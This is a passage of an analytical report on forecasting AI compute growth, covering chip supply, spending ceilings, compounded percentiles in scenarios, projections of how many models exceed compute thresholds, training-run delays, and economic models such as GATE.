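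Opposition from residents could lengthen them further. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues describe protests in many American communities over electricity prices, water and pollution in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*. Many candidates campaigned against data centres in the November 2026 elections. Their opposition may soon affect national law, since Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) predicts that the new Congress will put AI regulation near the top of its agenda. The IEA has not yet found a clear link between data centre growth and electricity prices, but local councils can refuse permits regardless.

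Local refusals to host data centres lower the world total of AI compute only if sites are scarcer than chips; otherwise the chips go somewhere else. Developers have announced about 24 GW of very large sites in the United Arab Emirates, India, Saudi Arabia and other countries outside the US, Europe and China. Europe 2031 similarly assumes that a European building programme would add nothing to the world total. But more than 70% of AI compute is in the United States, so a national restriction there would be much harder to get round than a few hundred local ones.

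### The AI 2027 forecast against the data

Dean projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25× a year, reaching 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. More efficient chips would contribute 1.35× a year and making more chips 1.65×. By late 2026, the first part of the forecast could be compared with sales-based estimates.

| | AI 2027 forecast, April 2025 | Epoch AI's data |
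|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute, end of 2024 | 460,000 | about 400,000 |
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
| Growth of the stock in 2025 | 2.1× | 3× |
| Leading company's share, end of 2025 | 9% | 10–15% (OpenAI) |
| AI data centre power, end of 2025 | 15 GW | about 30 GW |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | about 54 million, if sales grow 2.5× in 2026 |

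(Compute is in H100-equivalents.)

The forecast was close for 2025 but looks about a quarter too low for 2026. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports Epoch AI's finding that the stock grew 2.6× in the year to mid-2026, which also points to growth above Dean's 2.25×. Dean expected $600 billion of spending on AI data centres in 2026. The four largest companies alone are spending over $700 billion, though not all of it on AI. The 1.65× limits on packaging and memory were estimates of how fast suppliers would choose to expand, and they may have expanded faster in response to that much demand.

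The error in power has a different cause. Dean's numbers work out to about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent and Epoch AI's to about 1.5. Part of the gap could come from what each figure includes. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives an Epoch AI estimate of "over 10 gigawatts" for 15 million H100-equivalents. That is roughly 0.7 kilowatts each, about what an H100 uses without its server or cooling.

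Forecasts also depend on the date of the starting count. Satariano and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the world had about 20 million AI chips, and that the number would double every nine months and reach 200 million by the end of 2028. If the 20 million is Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025, the number would reach 200 million in mid-2028 at the same growth rate.

Dean's training runs are harder to check. The run ending in March 2027 uses 2×10²⁸ FLOP, while growth of 5× a year from Grok 4 would give about 8×10²⁷ FLOP. The difference may come from the share of compute given to one run, the factor outsiders know least about. Dean gave this run 36% of the leading company's compute for a full year, and few companies would leave so little for experiments and customers.

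The AI Futures Project originally expected 435 GW of AI compute by 2030. It has since lowered this to 300 GW, according to an earlier draft of the Europe 2031 page, which extended the new curve by one year to get 373 GW. The project lowered its forecast even though power use had run far ahead of the original. But Europe 2031, which says it follows the AI Futures Project here, expects the supply of EUV machines to slow growth in power from about 2.2× a year now to 1.25× by 2031. Growing from 30 GW at the beginning of 2026 to 300 GW at the end of 2030 requires an average of only 1.6× a year.

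### How long a few developers can outgrow the world

Frontier developers' compute has grown faster than the supply of chips because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 20% to 30% of the compute running worldwide. The total is probably still below half if the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta are included. The rest is used for other companies' models, recommendation systems for social media and advertising, and many smaller purposes.

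The formula for the date when spending reaches a ceiling also applies here, with the developers' compute in place of spending and the world's compute as the ceiling. The three developers' share starts at 25%. If their compute grows 4× a year and the world's grows 2.5×, their share reaches 100% after ln 4 ÷ ln 1.6, or about three years, at the end of 2028.

| Developers' growth | World's growth | Years from 25% to 50% | Years from 25% to 100% |
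|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4× | 2.5× | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 4× | 2× | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3× | 2.5× | 3.8 | 7.6 |

The starting share matters less. At growth rates of 4× and 2.5× a year, developers that start with 20% of the stock would reach 100% in 3.4 years, and developers that start with 30% would reach it in 2.6. The 2.5× is the growth of sales, and the stock is still growing a little faster. If the stock kept growing 2.7× a year, as it may in 2026, the developers would reach 100% in three and a half years.

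They are unlikely to get near 100%. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and need much of it for their own products, so half may be a more realistic limit for the other three. On the central assumptions, they would reach that in mid-2027. The share rises more slowly in Epoch AI's illustration because Epoch AI assumes that world compute grows 3× and counts only OpenAI and Anthropic, which start at 20% and take about five years to reach 80%.

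The share of AI compute that one developer can use seems to be rising. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 GW each by the end of 2026, up from 1.9 and about 1.4 GW a year earlier. If the world total grows 2.2× from 30 GW over that year, their combined share of power rises from 11% to between 15% and 18%. The price of an hour on an AI chip also rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, which suggests that buyers were competing for a limited supply. However, some of the change is compute moving between leading developers. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which raises Anthropic's share but leaves the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI unchanged.

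This limit is implicit in Dean's forecast. The leading company's compute grows 3.4× a year because the world's compute grows 2.25× and the company's share of it grows 1.5×. By the end of 2027, the company has 20% of the world's compute, and the share left for everyone outside the leading American developers and China has fallen from 41% to 22%. If the company's share kept growing at that rate, it would reach 100% around the end of 2031 and could grow no further.

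In the central case, growth in the developers' compute would fall from 4× a year to 2.5× once their share stopped rising, or to about 2× if lithography slows the industry as Europe 2031 forecasts. Progress would continue because even constant spending adds chips each year and the chips keep improving.

### The share that goes to one training run

The largest known training run, Grok 4, is far below this limit. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 and about a third as many a year earlier, so the average for the year was around 10 million. At 40% utilisation, that many could have performed about 1.3×10²⁹ FLOP over the year. Grok 4 used 5×10²⁶ FLOP, or 0.4% of that.

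If the compute used in the largest training run grows 5× a year and the world's compute grows 2.5×, the largest run's share doubles each year and would reach 100% in eight years. A more realistic limit is about 9% of a year's total, which is what a developer with 25% of the world's compute would use by putting half of it into one run for 8.6 months. At these growth rates, the largest run would reach 9% in early 2030. If runs stop getting longer in mid-2027 and training compute then grows 3.6× a year, it would reach 9% in early 2032.

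Chip supply barely limits how many models pass a fixed compute threshold. Epoch AI extrapolates that about 30 notable models will have been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. The chips running in 2025 could have trained more than a thousand such models that year.

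## Combining the drivers into scenarios and upper bounds

A forecaster turns drivers into a range by choosing a low, a middle and a high growth factor for each driver, then multiplying the low factors together, the middle ones together and the high ones together. The resulting range is very wide, and its top end needs careful interpretation.

### A four-year projection

The projection below starts from the price of the largest cluster, so run length is a separate factor. Utilisation stays constant.

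| Growth factor per year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest cluster | 1.5× | 3× | 4× |
| Price-performance | 1.3× | 1.4× | 1.6× |
| Run length | 1.0× | 1.13× | 1.31× |
| Training compute | 1.95× | 4.7× | 8.4× |
| Training compute over four years | 14× | 507× | 4,900× |

The run-length values come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), and the other values are illustrative. The last row is the annual product raised to the fourth power, so the high case is (4 × 1.6 × 1.31)⁴.

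The high case is about 340 times the low one. Spending contributes a factor of 51 to that gap, run length 2.9 and price-performance 2.3. Measured in orders of magnitude, two thirds of the gap comes from spending.

If spending on the largest cluster grew 4× a year, it would soon reach the limit of available money. Epoch AI priced a cluster of 400,000 Nvidia chips, due in mid-2026, at about $17 billion. If that price quadrupled every year, the largest cluster would cost $4.4 trillion in mid-2030, or about 13% of US GDP. If nobody can spend more than $1 trillion on one cluster, spending can grow at most 59-fold (1,000 ÷ 17) instead of 256-fold, and training compute grows about 1,100-fold, which is 23% of the high case. The $1 trillion limit also lowers the middle case, in which the largest cluster would otherwise cost $1.4 trillion.

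Run length needs a ceiling too. Epoch AI started from runs of 100 days, and four years of growth at 1.31× a year would lengthen them to 294 days, slightly past the 8.6 months (about 260 days) at which longer runs stop being worthwhile. But if runs have kept lengthening on trend, developers can now lengthen them by only another 15%.

| Training compute over four years | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
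| No ceilings | 14× | 507× | 4,900× |
| Cluster costs at most $1 trillion | 14× | 370× | 1,100× |
| Runs also lengthen by at most 15% | 14× | 260× | 440× |

With both ceilings, the high case is lower than the middle case was without them. It is still 1.7 times the middle case with ceilings, entirely because of price-performance. Two forecasters who disagree about whether spending grows 3× or 4× a year will therefore predict the same cluster in 2030 if they agree on the ceiling.

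The high case also has to fit within the world's supply of chips. Grok 4 used about 0.4% of the operations that the world's AI chips could have performed in 2025, and about 9% looked like a realistic limit for one run. Chip improvements reach every buyer, so if chips improve 1.6× a year and capex grows 1.7× a year, the world's compute would grow about 2.7× a year, or 55-fold in four years. A run that started at 0.4% and grew 4,900-fold in that time would need 36% of the world's compute, while one that grew 1,100-fold would need 8%, just inside the limit.

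Forecasters can also make a ceiling bind gradually. In an interactive model from 2023, Epoch AI used the formula

spending = M × (1 − e^(−S ÷ M))

where S is what spending would be without a limit and M is the limit. Spending is 63% of M when S reaches M, and 95% when S is three times M. With a $1 trillion limit, the middle case's cluster would cost about $750 billion and training compute would grow 275-fold instead of 370-fold. This seems sensible for a central forecast, since investors probably become reluctant well before they run out of money. In an upper bound it is risky, because it rules out spending that the limit itself allows.

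### What happens to percentiles when they multiply

The 90th percentile of a driver is the value it has only a 10% chance of exceeding. Multiplying the drivers' 90th percentiles gives the 90th percentile of compute only if the drivers always move together.

Multiplying the 90th percentiles of three independent drivers gives about the 99th percentile (98.7) of their product, if the drivers are log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve) and their logarithms have the same standard deviation σ. On a log scale, each driver's 90th percentile is 1.28σ above its median. Multiplying the drivers adds their logarithms, so the product of the three high values is 3.84σ above the median product. The standard deviation of the product's logarithm is only √3 × σ, or 1.73σ, because low draws for some drivers often offset high draws for others. The product of the three high values is therefore 3.84 ÷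 1.73 = 2.22 standard deviations above the median.

For n equally uncertain drivers, each set z standard deviations above its median, the product is

z × √(n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

standard deviations above its own median. Here ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of any two drivers: 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together exactly.

| Correlation between three drivers | Percentile of the product when each driver is at its 90th |
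|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7 |
| 0.25 | 96.5 |
| 0.5 | 94.2 |
| 1 | 90.0 |

The same thing happens at the bottom of the range. If the forecaster multiplies three independent 10th percentiles for the low case, the range from low to high covers 97% of outcomes, although each driver's range covers only 80%.

If each of three drivers has a 90th percentile that is three times its median, multiplying the 90th percentiles gives 27 times the median product. The true 90th percentile of the product is only 6.7 times the median. To get that result, the forecaster would have to set each driver at about its 77th percentile.

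Risk assessors have known this problem for decades as compounded conservatism. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (1994) finds that, for log-normal inputs, its size depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainties and the percentile chosen. The US Environmental Protection Agency faced the problem when deciding how thoroughly to clean up polluted "Superfund" sites. It wanted no more than 5–10% of the people potentially exposed to face a cancer risk above its goal. According to *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, the methods and exposure factors specified in the agency's guidance did not achieve this.

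The compounding is weaker when one driver is much more uncertain than the rest. In the four-year projection, the range for spending is roughly four times as wide as the range for either of the other drivers, on a logarithmic scale. If one of three independent drivers is four times as uncertain as each of the others, setting all three to their 90th percentiles puts their product at about its 96th or 97th percentile.

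Repeating a high value every year compounds as well. A forecaster who uses the 90th percentile of annual growth four years running assumes that a fast year is always followed by another. If growth instead varied independently from year to year, three drivers over four years would be 12 separate draws, and total growth would have about a 1 in 200,000 chance of exceeding the product of their 90th percentiles. Actual growth falls between perfect persistence and independence. The 2023 surge in chip sales didn't repeat in the next two years, but growth stayed high.

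Correlations between AI drivers are hard to estimate from a few years of data. An investment boom could raise several drivers together, which would bring the product of their high estimates closer to the 90th percentile for total compute. Measurement errors can have the opposite effect. Errors in the cost of past runs and in operations per dollar are negatively correlated and partly cancel, so multiplying the high estimates of both would overstate the compute those runs used.

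Forecasters can avoid multiplying percentiles by running a simulation. In the 2023 model, Epoch AI drew a random value for each driver, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times, so it could read any percentile off the results. It also drew the spending ceiling at random, with an 80% interval from 0.0137% to 1.46% of world output, or roughly $16 billion to $1.7 trillion. But a simulation only accounts for correlations between drivers if the forecaster includes them. Epoch AI drew each driver separately, so fast growth in spending was no more likely to coincide with fast progress in hardware than with slow progress.

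### Hard limits, high percentiles and stress tests

People use "upper bound" for at least three different things, which support different claims.

A *hard limit* is a value that a quantity can't exceed while some stated fact holds. For example, no developer can use more than 100% of the world's chips, and chipmakers can't print more advanced wafers than their EUV machines can process. A hard limit supports an unqualified claim that something won't happen before a certain date. Multiplying hard limits gives another hard limit, however the drivers are correlated, though the product may be too loose to be useful.

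A *high percentile* is a claim about probability, such as a 5% chance that someone trains a model with more than 10²⁹ FLOP by 2029. Estimating it requires a distribution for every driver and an assumption about how the drivers correlate. One outcome in twenty should exceed a well-calibrated 95th percentile, so a single outcome above it doesn't refute the forecast.

A *stress test* is an extreme but consistent scenario with no probability attached. In climate research, RCP8.5 was designed as a stress test. A regulator can use one to check whether its staff could cope with 500 large models, but not as evidence that there will be no more than 500.

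The 1,100-fold case above is a stress test, even though it includes a ceiling, because the $1 trillion is a judgement about investors and 1.6× is a fast rate of improvement for chips, not a limit. Multiplying a hard limit on one driver by a high percentile of another never produces a hard limit.

A reasonable rule for choosing the values in a stress test is to weigh scientific plausibility and caution equally. Some members of a National Academies committee wanted the EPA to judge its default assumptions this way. If caution were the only standard, a forecaster could always make a scenario more cautious by making it more extreme.

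An upper bound on the compute developers can afford gives the earliest date by which they could meet a requirement, whereas an upper bound on the requirement gives the latest. Epoch AI's 2023 model compared the compute developers could afford with the compute needed to train transformative AI. Epoch AI called its estimate of the requirement a "soft-upper bound" because somebody might find a method that needs less compute. To get a central estimate, it multiplied the requirement's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, so a requirement of 10³² FLOP became 10³⁰ FLOP.

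### Epoch AI's projection of model counts

In May 2025 Epoch AI used scenarios to estimate how many notable models would exceed fixed compute thresholds. Its database counts a model as notable if it is state of the art, highly cited, widely used, expensive to train or historically significant. The projection has six inputs and works in four steps:

1. Multiply the price of the largest cluster by price-performance and run length to get the largest training run of each year.
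2. Take the historical distribution of training compute from 2010 to 2024, expressed as fractions of the largest run.
3. Reshape that distribution so that the chosen number of models have more than a tenth of the largest run's compute.
4. Draw as many models from it as developers are expected to publish that year, and count those above the threshold.

Epoch AI varied three inputs between scenarios: the price of the largest cluster, the total number of models and the number of models near the largest run. The 80% interval around each scenario comes from the probability distributions Epoch AI used for price-performance and run length, and from uncertainty in the shape of the compute distribution.

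| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models published in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, near the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| First model above 10²⁸ FLOP | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

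In the conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters already under construction and then stop spending more, because progress has disappointed them. In the aggressive one, investors expect AI to bring in trillions of dollars within a decade. Epoch AI concedes that low investment and few models near the frontier wouldn't necessarily occur together, but it combined them because they give the lowest count. The outer scenarios are therefore stress tests, and the 80% interval around each one doesn't measure how likely that scenario is. Epoch AI's scenarios aren't arbitrary, because they roughly match the average forecasts of 13 of its staff for investment in 2028 and the number of models near the frontier in 2027.

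The median scenario assumes a substantial slowdown in investment growth, although Epoch AI describes it as a continuation of past trends. Epoch AI started from a $3 billion cluster at the beginning of 2025 and cited investment growth of about 3× a year, which would lead to $730 billion by the start of 2030. The scenario reaches $200 billion, which requires growth of only 2.3× a year.

Epoch AI lowered its figures after checking them against electricity supply. Its inputs set the size of the largest training run, but other models also need chips, and in the median scenario total training compute is about five times that of the largest run. To estimate power demand, Epoch AI added up the operations for all of each year's models, calculated how many of the best chips could perform them if they ran all year, and multiplied by the power each chip needs. The first drafts needed too much power in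 2030, so Epoch AI made the largest cluster cheaper. It halved the aggressive scenario's figure, which had been $2 trillion, and cut the median scenario's by about a third, from roughly $300 billion.

After the cut, training in the median scenario needs about 50 GW in 2030, half of the 100 GW that Epoch AI expected all AI to have. The aggressive scenario still needs 700 GW. Epoch AI called this "plausible but unlikely", on the grounds that the highest estimate in a RAND report was also around 700 GW. But elsewhere on the same page, Epoch AI says RAND's forecasts for 2030 range from 45 to 327 GW.

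Chip supply makes the aggressive scenario look even less plausible. If the EUV machines expected by 2030 made only AI chips from 2026 onwards, they could add 580–660 GW to the 30 GW that existed at the start of 2026. The scenario needs slightly more than that for training, not counting the chips needed to run models. Better machines could increase the supply, but spending $1 trillion on the largest cluster is at or beyond the limit of what is possible by 2030, at least if so many other developers also build very large clusters.

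This undermines the count of 528 less than one might expect. The largest cluster costs 33 times as much in the aggressive scenario as in the conservative one, but the count is only about 9 times as high. By 2030 the largest training run is so far above 10²⁶ FLOP that making it even larger adds few models to the count. A count with a threshold of 10²⁸ FLOP depends much more on investment.

In its sensitivity analysis, Epoch AI varied one input at a time from its lowest to its highest value and recorded how much the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP changed. The number of models near the largest run mattered a lot at first, because 10²⁶ FLOP was close to the frontier, but hardly mattered by 2030. The total number of models and the shape of the distribution had large effects throughout. For example, using the distribution from 2010 instead of the one from 2017 could change the count by up to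 a factor of two. Investment mattered less than either, and price-performance and run length hardly mattered.

Epoch AI attributes that last result to its uncertainty about investment, which spans a factor of about 300 in 2030, compared with 3 to 10 for hardware and run length. The scenario values for investment span a factor of only 33, so the 300 doesn't describe the scenarios. The ranking is still plausible, since spending also dominated the four-year projection.

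Even the aggressive count isn't an upper bound on the number of models a regulator might face. Epoch AI leaves out models that developers never announce, and it counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. It also warns that, for thresholds far below the frontier, the true number of published models could easily be four times as high.

### Starting from the total instead

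Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, approached the same question from the opposite direction, starting with a projection of the total compute used for AI. They set aside a share for training and divided it among models of different sizes. In their projection, total compute grows about 4.1× a year, and training of released models gets 40% of it in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

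To divide the training compute, they used a regularity in data from 2017 to 2023. If m is a model's compute as a fraction of the year's largest run, then

share of training compute spent on models of size m or smaller = mᵏ

with k between about 0.9 and 1.1. When k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest run take 90% of the compute, those in the next tenfold band down take 9%, and so on. Kumar and Manning then filled each band with randomly sized models until its compute ran out.

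Kumar and Manning also needed the size of the largest run, which they set at between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute. Because that total is fixed, a bigger largest run leaves room for fewer models. In their example with 10³⁰ FLOP, each tenfold band has room for 56 typical models if the largest run takes 5% of the total, but only 5 if it takes 50%. In Epoch AI's method, a bigger largest run raises the count because the size of every other model rises with it. A forecaster who wants a high count would therefore assume a large frontier run in Epoch AI's method, but a small share for that run in Kumar and Manning's.

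| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Epoch AI, median scenario | Kumar and Manning, median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 10 | 7 (3–11) |
| End of 2026 | about 30 | 24 (12–38) |
| End of 2027 | 80 | 47 (27–81) |
| End of 2028 | – | 81 (45–148) |
| End of 2029 | 235 | – |

The two methods give similar forecasts at first, but by the end of 2027 Epoch AI's median is almost at the top of Kumar and Manning's interval. The early agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both teams used Epoch AI's database of notable models.

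The 4.1× annual growth rate is a weak point. It is a weighted average of 6.3×, the historical growth in training compute across the database, and 3.4×, from the AI 2027 compute forecast, which gets three times the weight. But in that forecast, 3.4× is the growth in the leading company's compute, while the world's compute grows only 2.25×. Kumar and Manning treat the company's rising share of the world's chips as a rising share of chips devoted to AI. Replacing 3.4× with 2.25× would lower the average to about 3.3× a year. When Kumar and Manning tested slower growth of about 3.7× a year, the median for the end of 2028 fell from 81 models to 64, so growth of 3.3× would probably lower it further.

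Other choices push the count up. Notable models are a selective sample that misses many smaller ones, so Kumar and Manning tried giving smaller models more of the compute, with k between 0.5 and 0.7. The median number above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028 rose to 113, and the number above 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, more than doubled, from 165 to 359. (They also tried a much larger share of compute for training, but printed the same results for it as for a smaller change in k, so at least one of those two tables must be wrong.)

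Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020–2023, and every observed count fell within its 90% intervals. This was an easier test than a real forecast because they had fitted the model to data that included those years. Epoch AI's back-test held out the later years.

The number of models above a threshold is much steadier if the threshold moves with the frontier. Kumar and Manning estimate that about 14 to 16 new models a year will have more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Across the years to 2028, their 90% intervals range from 6 to 35. Epoch AI's median scenario has 11 such models in 2030, but its aggressive scenario has 56.

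### Capacity and choice

All of these bounds describe what developers could do with their money, chips and electricity. The chips running in 2025 could have trained more than a thousand models at 10²⁶ FLOP each, but Epoch AI's median projection was only ten such models by the end of that year. Developers used the rest of the capacity for other things.

AI developers sometimes postpone a training run they could start. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. The main reasons were to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and no incident had prompted the decision, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic will extend the delay if safety progress falls short, according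 to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had also paused training for two weeks, after a hack involving the AI company Hugging Face, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (Kahn, 2026).

Such a delay is a small error in a forecast of the most likely compute, since six weeks of growth at 5× a year is a factor of 1.2. The delay does not affect an upper bound, because Anthropic kept its chips and contracts and could have started the run. If Anthropic buys more chips while it waits, the run may end up larger.

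A delayed run doesn't necessarily leave chips idle either. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would spend the time and compute on post-training, which outsiders can't easily check. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, notes that research continues during the delay. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, modelled the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities and got a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low.

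A forecaster can use a capacity bound to argue that nobody will train a model of a given size before some date, but not that somebody will have trained one by then. The argument still holds if a company chooses to wait, but lowering the bound because of that delay would be a mistake, since the company can end it at any time and its competitors may not be waiting. Amodei wants the government to be able to block training runs that pose an unacceptable risk. A law granting that power, if enforced, could reasonably count as a limit on the developers it covers.

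## How the drivers affect one another and what follows for capability forecasts

The drivers affect one another, and a forecaster who raises one while leaving the others alone ignores this. Cheaper AI changes how much people spend on it, heavy spending makes chips scarce, and developers need chips for the experiments that improve their algorithms. These links complicate forecasts of compute, and they matter even more for turning a bound on compute into a bound on what AI can do.

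### Whether cheaper AI raises or lowers spending

DeepSeek's V3 model performed at least as well as Meta's largest Llama 3 model with about a tenth of the training compute. Many commentators concluded that developers would need fewer chips, but Epoch AI argued at the time that developers would buy more.

The answer depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how readily buyers replace other goods with AI when AI gets cheaper. If σ is constant, then

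spending on AI ÷ spending on everything else ∝ (price of AI ÷ price of everything else)^(1 − σ)

Halving the price of AI doubles the ratio on the left when σ is 2, leaves it unchanged when σ is 1, and lowers it by 29% when σ is 0.5.

While AI is a small part of the economy, σ is also roughly the percentage by which AI use rises when its price falls by 1%. Suppose a year of algorithmic progress cuts the operations needed for every task to a third, and prices fall in line with costs. Use then rises by a factor of 3^σ, and the total number of operations changes by a factor of 3^(σ − 1).

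| σ | Use of AI | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.2× | 0.72× |
| 1 | 3× | 1× |
| 1.5 | 5.2× | 1.7× |

A forecaster who multiplies a fixed amount of compute by a 3× gain implicitly assumes that σ equals 1. If σ is higher, fast algorithmic progress and high spending belong in the same scenario.

The history of computing offers mixed evidence. The cost of a computation fell more than a trillion-fold between 1945 and 2006. Computers' share of US GDP rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, which suggests an elasticity above one. But the share has since fallen to about 0.6%, even though computing kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that markets became saturated, since a person has little use for a second phone.

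Epoch AI expects AI to be different for two reasons. Better algorithms make a large training run more valuable, because the same compute yields a better model. And if AI can replace workers, cheaper AI shifts spending away from wages, which make up about 60% of US GDP. Spending on computing hardware could then grow about 100-fold as a share of GDP.

Epoch AI's direct evidence is weaker. Epoch points out that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly. But spending might have risen just as fast with slower progress in algorithms, because making models larger also improved them. The argument about wages is more convincing, though it applies only if AI becomes able to do most of the work people do.

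Energy modellers have assumed a much weaker response to price. In *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) simulated US electricity use to 2050, assuming that a 1% fall in the price of AI computing raises demand by 0.7%. Varying this figure from 0.2% to 1.2% changed electricity use by no more than 5%. The assumed response to income had a far larger effect. In their main case, demand for AI rises 2.5% for each 1% of income growth, and raising that figure to 3.5% increased mid-century electricity use by about 150%.

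These elasticities come from studies of other markets, including internet services and Bitcoin, so they aren't evidence about AI. They also produce slow growth. With constant energy efficiency, AI data centres in the main case use about 420 terawatt-hours in 2030 and 830 in 2050, a doubling in 20 years, while newly sold AI compute currently more than doubles every year. The assumptions might suit a mature industry, but they don't suit a forecast of the next five years.

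### Scarce chips and rising prices

The analysis so far assumes that suppliers can meet extra demand without raising prices. If developers double their spending and chipmakers can produce only 50% more chips, the average price of a chip rises by a third and price-performance falls by a quarter. A high scenario that combines fast growth in spending with fast growth in price-performance can therefore require more chips than chipmakers can produce. Suppliers do expand capacity, but slowly. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and that its customers still wanted more.

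Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares token supply with demand. To estimate supply, it calculates how fast Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could run Kimi K2.6, a large open model. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Their calculating speed limits how fast they can read the user's text, and then the speed at which they write the answer, one token at a time, depends mostly on how fast they can read from memory. Epoch AI adjusts the result using 111 real tests of an almost identical model.

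| Length of request (tokens read, tokens written) | Output tokens per second, all these chips |
|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million |

This capacity grows about 3.4× a year. Epoch AI estimated demand by assuming that every software engineer who uses AI daily would use as much as staff at Meta and Apple do, or may do. That gives 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. The estimate that demand grows about 10× a year is based on the number of tokens that Google and the industry as a whole process.

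If both trends continue, the ratio of demand to supply will grow by a factor of 2.9 a year (10 ÷ 3.4). The highest demand estimate would exceed the capacity for medium-length requests within five months, while the lowest would take more than four years to exceed the capacity for short ones. For the longest requests, the highest estimate is already eight times the supply. Epoch AI's conclusion that a shortage is probably near seems reasonable for coding agents, which read a lot of text, but much less certain for ordinary chatbots. The 10× growth in demand also combines large and small models, so demand for large ones may be growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page has since put a year's growth in capacity for running agents at 4.6×, which is still less than half the growth in demand.

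When demand outgrows supply, prices have to rise until buyers cut their use enough to match supply. If demand at constant prices grows 2.9× a year relative to supply, and a 1% price rise cuts use by 1.5%, prices have to double every year. If a 1% price rise cuts use by only 0.7%, prices have to rise 4.7-fold every year. Actual increases should be smaller because many users can switch to smaller models, which keep getting better. Epoch AI expects large models to become more expensive and go mainly to people whose work justifies the cost. Anthropic has also rationed its models by lowering usage limits at busy times.

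Scarcity also affects training, because a developer that could sell all its chip time to customers at a high price gives up more revenue for each hour of training. It may then use a smaller share of its chips for training, even if its total compute grows as forecast.

### GATE: equations in place of fixed growth rates

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of AI and the economy that calculates the growth of each driver instead of taking it as given. Software efficiency S is the number of reference-year operations that one operation today is worth. It improves according to

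growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

R is the money spent on software research, and θ sets how productive that research is. If φ is positive, further improvements get harder to find as software gets better. Doubling research spending multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. Hardware efficiency H, the operations per year that a dollar of chips provides, follows an equation of the same form with its own parameters.

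Both growth rates also shrink as technology approaches an assumed maximum. When software is halfway to its maximum, measured in orders of magnitude, it improves at half the rate it otherwise would.

The stock of effective compute, C, is the physical stock of compute Q multiplied by S. It changes according to

dC/dt = C × (dS/dt ÷ S) − δ × C + I × H × S

The stock grows through better software on all existing chips and through new chips, and it loses a fraction δ each year as chips fail or become obsolete. I is the value of the new chips in dollars per year. *GATE* cites an estimate of about 30% a year for δ.

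Software gains apply to the whole stock of chips because developers can run a better program on every chip they own, while a better chip design improves only new chips. If developers with 100 units of compute buy another 100 and retire no chips, effective compute reaches 200. If software efficiency also doubles, it reaches 400. If hardware efficiency doubles instead, it reaches 300, because the same money buys 200 new units. The hardware gain spreads to the rest of the stock only as developers replace old chips.

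*GATE* also makes rapid expansion more expensive. Let g be the new compute added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. The cost of adding it, compared with a world without bottlenecks, is

((1 + a × g)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a × g)

where a and χ set how severe the bottlenecks are, and χ is above 2. With a = 1 and χ = 3, chosen here only for illustration, adding half the existing stock in a year costs 1.6 times as much per chip as it would without bottlenecks, and adding twice the existing stock costs 4.3 times as much. The second case looks too severe for recent years, since the world's compute stock tripled in 2025 while buyers were getting more performance per dollar.

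In the rest of the model, more effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy. This raises output, which funds more chips and research, and these increase effective compute further. Something similar already happens with revenue. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a feedback loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which buys more compute.

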